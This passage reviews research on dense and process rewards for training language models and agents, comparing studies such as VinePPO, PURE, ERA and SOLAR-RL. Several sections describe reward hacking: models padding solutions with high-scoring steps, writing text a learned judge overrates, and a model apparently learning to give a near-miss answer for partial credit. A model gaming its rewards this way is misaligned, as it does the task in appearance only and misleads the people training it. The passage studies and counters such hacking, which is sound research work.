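The two studies calculated their dense rewards from different information. VinePPO's came from the model's own attempts, so they added no information when every attempt failed. Clay and colleagues calculated theirs from the quotation and from milestones written by someone who had the solution, so a partly right answer could earn some reward even if the model had never succeeded.

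This explains why VinePPO had nothing to learn from, but two results suggest that the source of the reward is not the whole explanation.

Prakash and Buvanesh tested two provers that could already solve the hard graph task. One, trained only on medium-sized graphs, solved it about 65% of the time and gave non-zero step rewards about 50% of the time. The other, trained on a mixture of medium and hard graphs, solved it about 85% of the time and gave non-zero step rewards about 60% of the time. The model trained with these rewards still learned nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repetition.

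Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model. The provers may also have been too strong. The method counted a prover as successful if any of four attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a prover that succeeds on 65% of them would count as successful 98% of the time from the start of a problem, so good steps could barely raise the estimate.

Clay and colleagues' dense rewards also failed whenever the measured success rate started at zero. Qwen3-8B never learned the quotation, and its reward stayed flat throughout training. The length of its answers may have contributed, since a 1,000-character reply can score at most 0.068 even if it contains the whole quotation. On the competition problem, the suppressed model raised its average dense reward to about 0.6 but never answered 117.

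Clay and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But the model could also have learned to avoid 117 and always answer 118, which would give the same average because 118 earns 0.6 with or without correct working. If so, the reward for a near miss became the goal, as the flat bonus for picking up the key did.

The studies are therefore compatible. Neither recorded a dense reward succeeding from a measured success rate of zero, and all of Clay and colleagues' gains on unmodified models started from rates between 0.3% and 4%. (A measured zero is not always a true one. No successes in 10,000 samples is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.03%, and none in 128 with a rate of up to about 2%.)

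Researchers would need to swap the methods to separate the effect of the reward's source from that of the starting rate. They could reward the graph model for each correct node in its path and train Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation with VinePPO. If the graph model then learned, the source would matter more than the starting rate. Until then, the safest reading is that an accurate dense reward can greatly speed up learning from rare successes, but is unproven when there are none.

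### Process rewards and how models exploit them

Even when successes are common, outcome rewards can teach a model to guess answers and make up the reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward for a valid argument and an invented one. Process rewards address this by scoring the steps, usually with a second model called a process reward model.

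DeepSeek decided against process reward models for R1. According to its 2025 paper, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a given step is correct. Models did not label steps reliably enough, and human labeling would not scale. DeepSeek also expected that a learned judge would lead to reward hacking, and that retraining it would take extra resources and complicate the whole process. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used rules that checked the final answer and the format.

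Another 2025 paper, *Stop Summation* by Jie Cheng and colleagues, attributes much of this hacking to how algorithms combine step rewards. Reinforcement learning normally adds them up, so a model can gain by writing more steps that score well, whether or not they help. The paper's method, PURE, instead values a solution by its lowest-scoring remaining step.

A made-up example with three solutions shows the difference. The first solution has a serious error in its third step. The second is correct. The third copies the first and adds three harmless restatements of the question.

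| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Error plus padding | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

The padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one under the sum, but lower under the minimum. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with sums collapsed almost immediately. Training with minimums reached the same reasoning performance as training on checked answers, in 30% as many steps.

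The minimum can also be exploited, because a single true but useless sentence contains no bad step and can score well without answering the question. This is one reason to keep some outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues found that adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced hacking further.

Some methods, such as VinePPO, reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. This also avoids padding, because a restatement that leaves the chance unchanged earns nothing. But if a learned judge estimates that chance, the model can still learn to write text that the judge overrates.

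Clay and colleagues added rules to stop models from exploiting the milestone rewards. They deducted 0.3 from solutions that kept repeating steps without reaching the answer, because models often return to early steps that have earned partial credit. They deducted 0.5 from solutions that did not present the final answer in the required format. The five milestones were worth 0.6 in total, so a correct answer in the right format always earned more than a wrong one. These rules depended on knowing the problem in detail, including its most likely wrong answer, and the researchers describe the set-up as idealised.

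A simpler protection is to give process rewards only when the final answer is correct. The practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends making rewards depend on correctness when a model starts to exploit a combination of them. In one of Verma's own training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

However, a strict version of this rule makes the reward sparse again. If the model never gets the answer right, it never earns a process reward, even though that is when it most needs one. Verma's advice partly avoids this problem by applying the rule last. Developers should first train the model on examples, then add partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and make rewards depend on correctness only once hacking appears.

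### Agents with longer tasks

If dense rewards mainly make up for rare successes, they should help more as tasks get longer. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this from a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model learned simulated household tasks, which often take 20 steps or more, and shorter tasks with a robot arm.

The model learned first from recorded examples, then by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward for success and a one-time reward for each subgoal it reached. On household tasks, the subgoals were conditions that the simulator already used to define success, and the model lost reward for attempting impossible actions, such as picking up an object with its hand full. On robot-arm tasks, the subgoal was to bring the gripper near the right object, and the model also gained or lost reward according to how accurately it described the scene.

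These are its average success rates on kinds of task that it had not trained on:

| Training | Household tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 47% | 32.3% |
| Examples, then success reward only | 46% | About 41.7% |
| Examples, then all rewards | 60% | 43.8% |

On household tasks, reinforcement learning with the success reward alone did not improve the model beyond its performance after training on examples, so the whole gain came from the added rewards. On robot-arm tasks, the success reward alone produced most of the improvement. The remaining 2.1 points probably amount to two tasks, since the scores suggest the test had 96.

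This fits the idea that dense rewards matter more in longer tasks, but the added rewards also differed between the two sets of tasks. The household tasks rewarded subgoals that were parts of the finished job, while the other tasks rewarded getting near an object, which is only the first step. Either kind of added reward alone helped much less than both together.

Better credit assignment helped about as much as the added rewards on household tasks, and more on robot-arm tasks. When the researchers estimated a value for each turn instead of each word or word fragment, success rose by 12 points on household tasks and 8.4 on robot-arm tasks. This changed only how the model learned, so it could not introduce a loophole in the reward.

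Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, compared tasks of different lengths more directly. They trained a model to operate Android phones from screenshots, using about 15,000 recorded expert sessions and no live phone. At each step of a recording, the model proposed eight actions, and the system compared each with the expert's action. It rewarded only the steps before the first invalid action and penalised errors. An extra penalty that grew with the number of errors discouraged the model from collecting step rewards over long, faulty sessions.

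On the more demanding instructions, the model trained with dense rewards reached an accuracy of about 0.70 on tasks of 6 to 13 steps, compared with 0.66 to 0.67 for GRPO with one reward for the whole session. Its advantage roughly doubled on tasks of 14 steps or more, where its accuracy peaked at about 0.66, compared with 0.58 to 0.60 for GRPO. GRPO's average reward also collapsed after about 600 training steps, while the dense-reward model's kept rising.

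Accuracy here means agreement with the expert's recorded actions, and the dense reward measures nearly the same thing. Both would count a sensible alternative route as an error. Zhou and colleagues also tested their model on live Android tasks and it completed 33.7% of them, but they gave no GRPO result for comparison. The study is good evidence that step rewards help a model follow long demonstrations, but weaker evidence that they help it finish long tasks.

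In *CubeBench*, by contrast, dense feedback made no difference on long tasks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to solve Rubik's cubes that were either 1 to 4 moves from the solution (short tasks) or 8 to 20 moves away (long tasks). After each move, some models received a score for the change in the number of correct stickers, the number of complete faces, or an estimate of the remaining distance.

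Every model scored zero on the long puzzles, with or without this feedback. Results on the short puzzles varied. When GPT-5, the best model tested, was given views of the cube from one corner at a time, its pass rate rose from 5% without feedback to 50% with the sticker score. When it was given the whole cube as text, its pass rate fell from 75% without feedback to 65% with the sticker score and 50% with the distance estimate.

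The models read the scores as they worked, but the researchers did not train them on those scores, so the zero shows only that such feedback did not make up for weak planning in 2025 models. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a program that finds the shortest solution, it solved every long puzzle presented as text. Counts of correct stickers can also mislead, because solving a cube usually means temporarily disturbing parts that are already right.

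### Agents trained from scratch

Any agent has a problem when all its attempts score zero, but language models start with a great deal of knowledge, and most of the successes above depended on it.

ERA shows this most clearly. When the researchers skipped the first stage and began reinforcement learning with the original model, it scored zero on every task. That model had already learned from huge amounts of text and images, but not the particular skills the tasks required. An agent with random starting parameters would have even less to build on. *SOLAR-RL* describes some of its models as trained "from scratch", but they too started from a pretrained model and skipped only an earlier stage of phone training.

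Clay and colleagues' experiments with random rewards show how much a pretrained model can contribute to the results of training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a small set of maths questions and rewarded its answers at random, regardless of whether they were right. Its maths scores still rose. They attribute this to training reinforcing what the model already tended to write, which leaned towards correct maths. OLMo 3, a model without that tendency, fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths problems under similar training. An agent that begins with random behaviour has no useful tendencies for such training to strengthen, so gains on a pretrained model may be poor evidence of what that agent would learn from the same reward.

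*CubeBench* includes a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, without language-model pretraining. It solved 75% of the short puzzles, matching GPT-5, but none of the long ones. McAleer and colleagues' network, which also had no pretraining, solved every scrambled cube in its test, so an agent without a language model's knowledge can solve the long puzzles if it is trained and searches differently.

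Training on easier versions of a task is probably the remedy that carries over best beyond language models, since similar curricula have worked for simulated robots. The step rewards in VinePPO carry over less well. A language model can easily restart from any point in a half-written answer, because the text so far is the whole state. A robot can do this only in a simulator that restores saved states. Randomness would also make each estimate of a step's value less certain, so the robot would need more attempts from every point.
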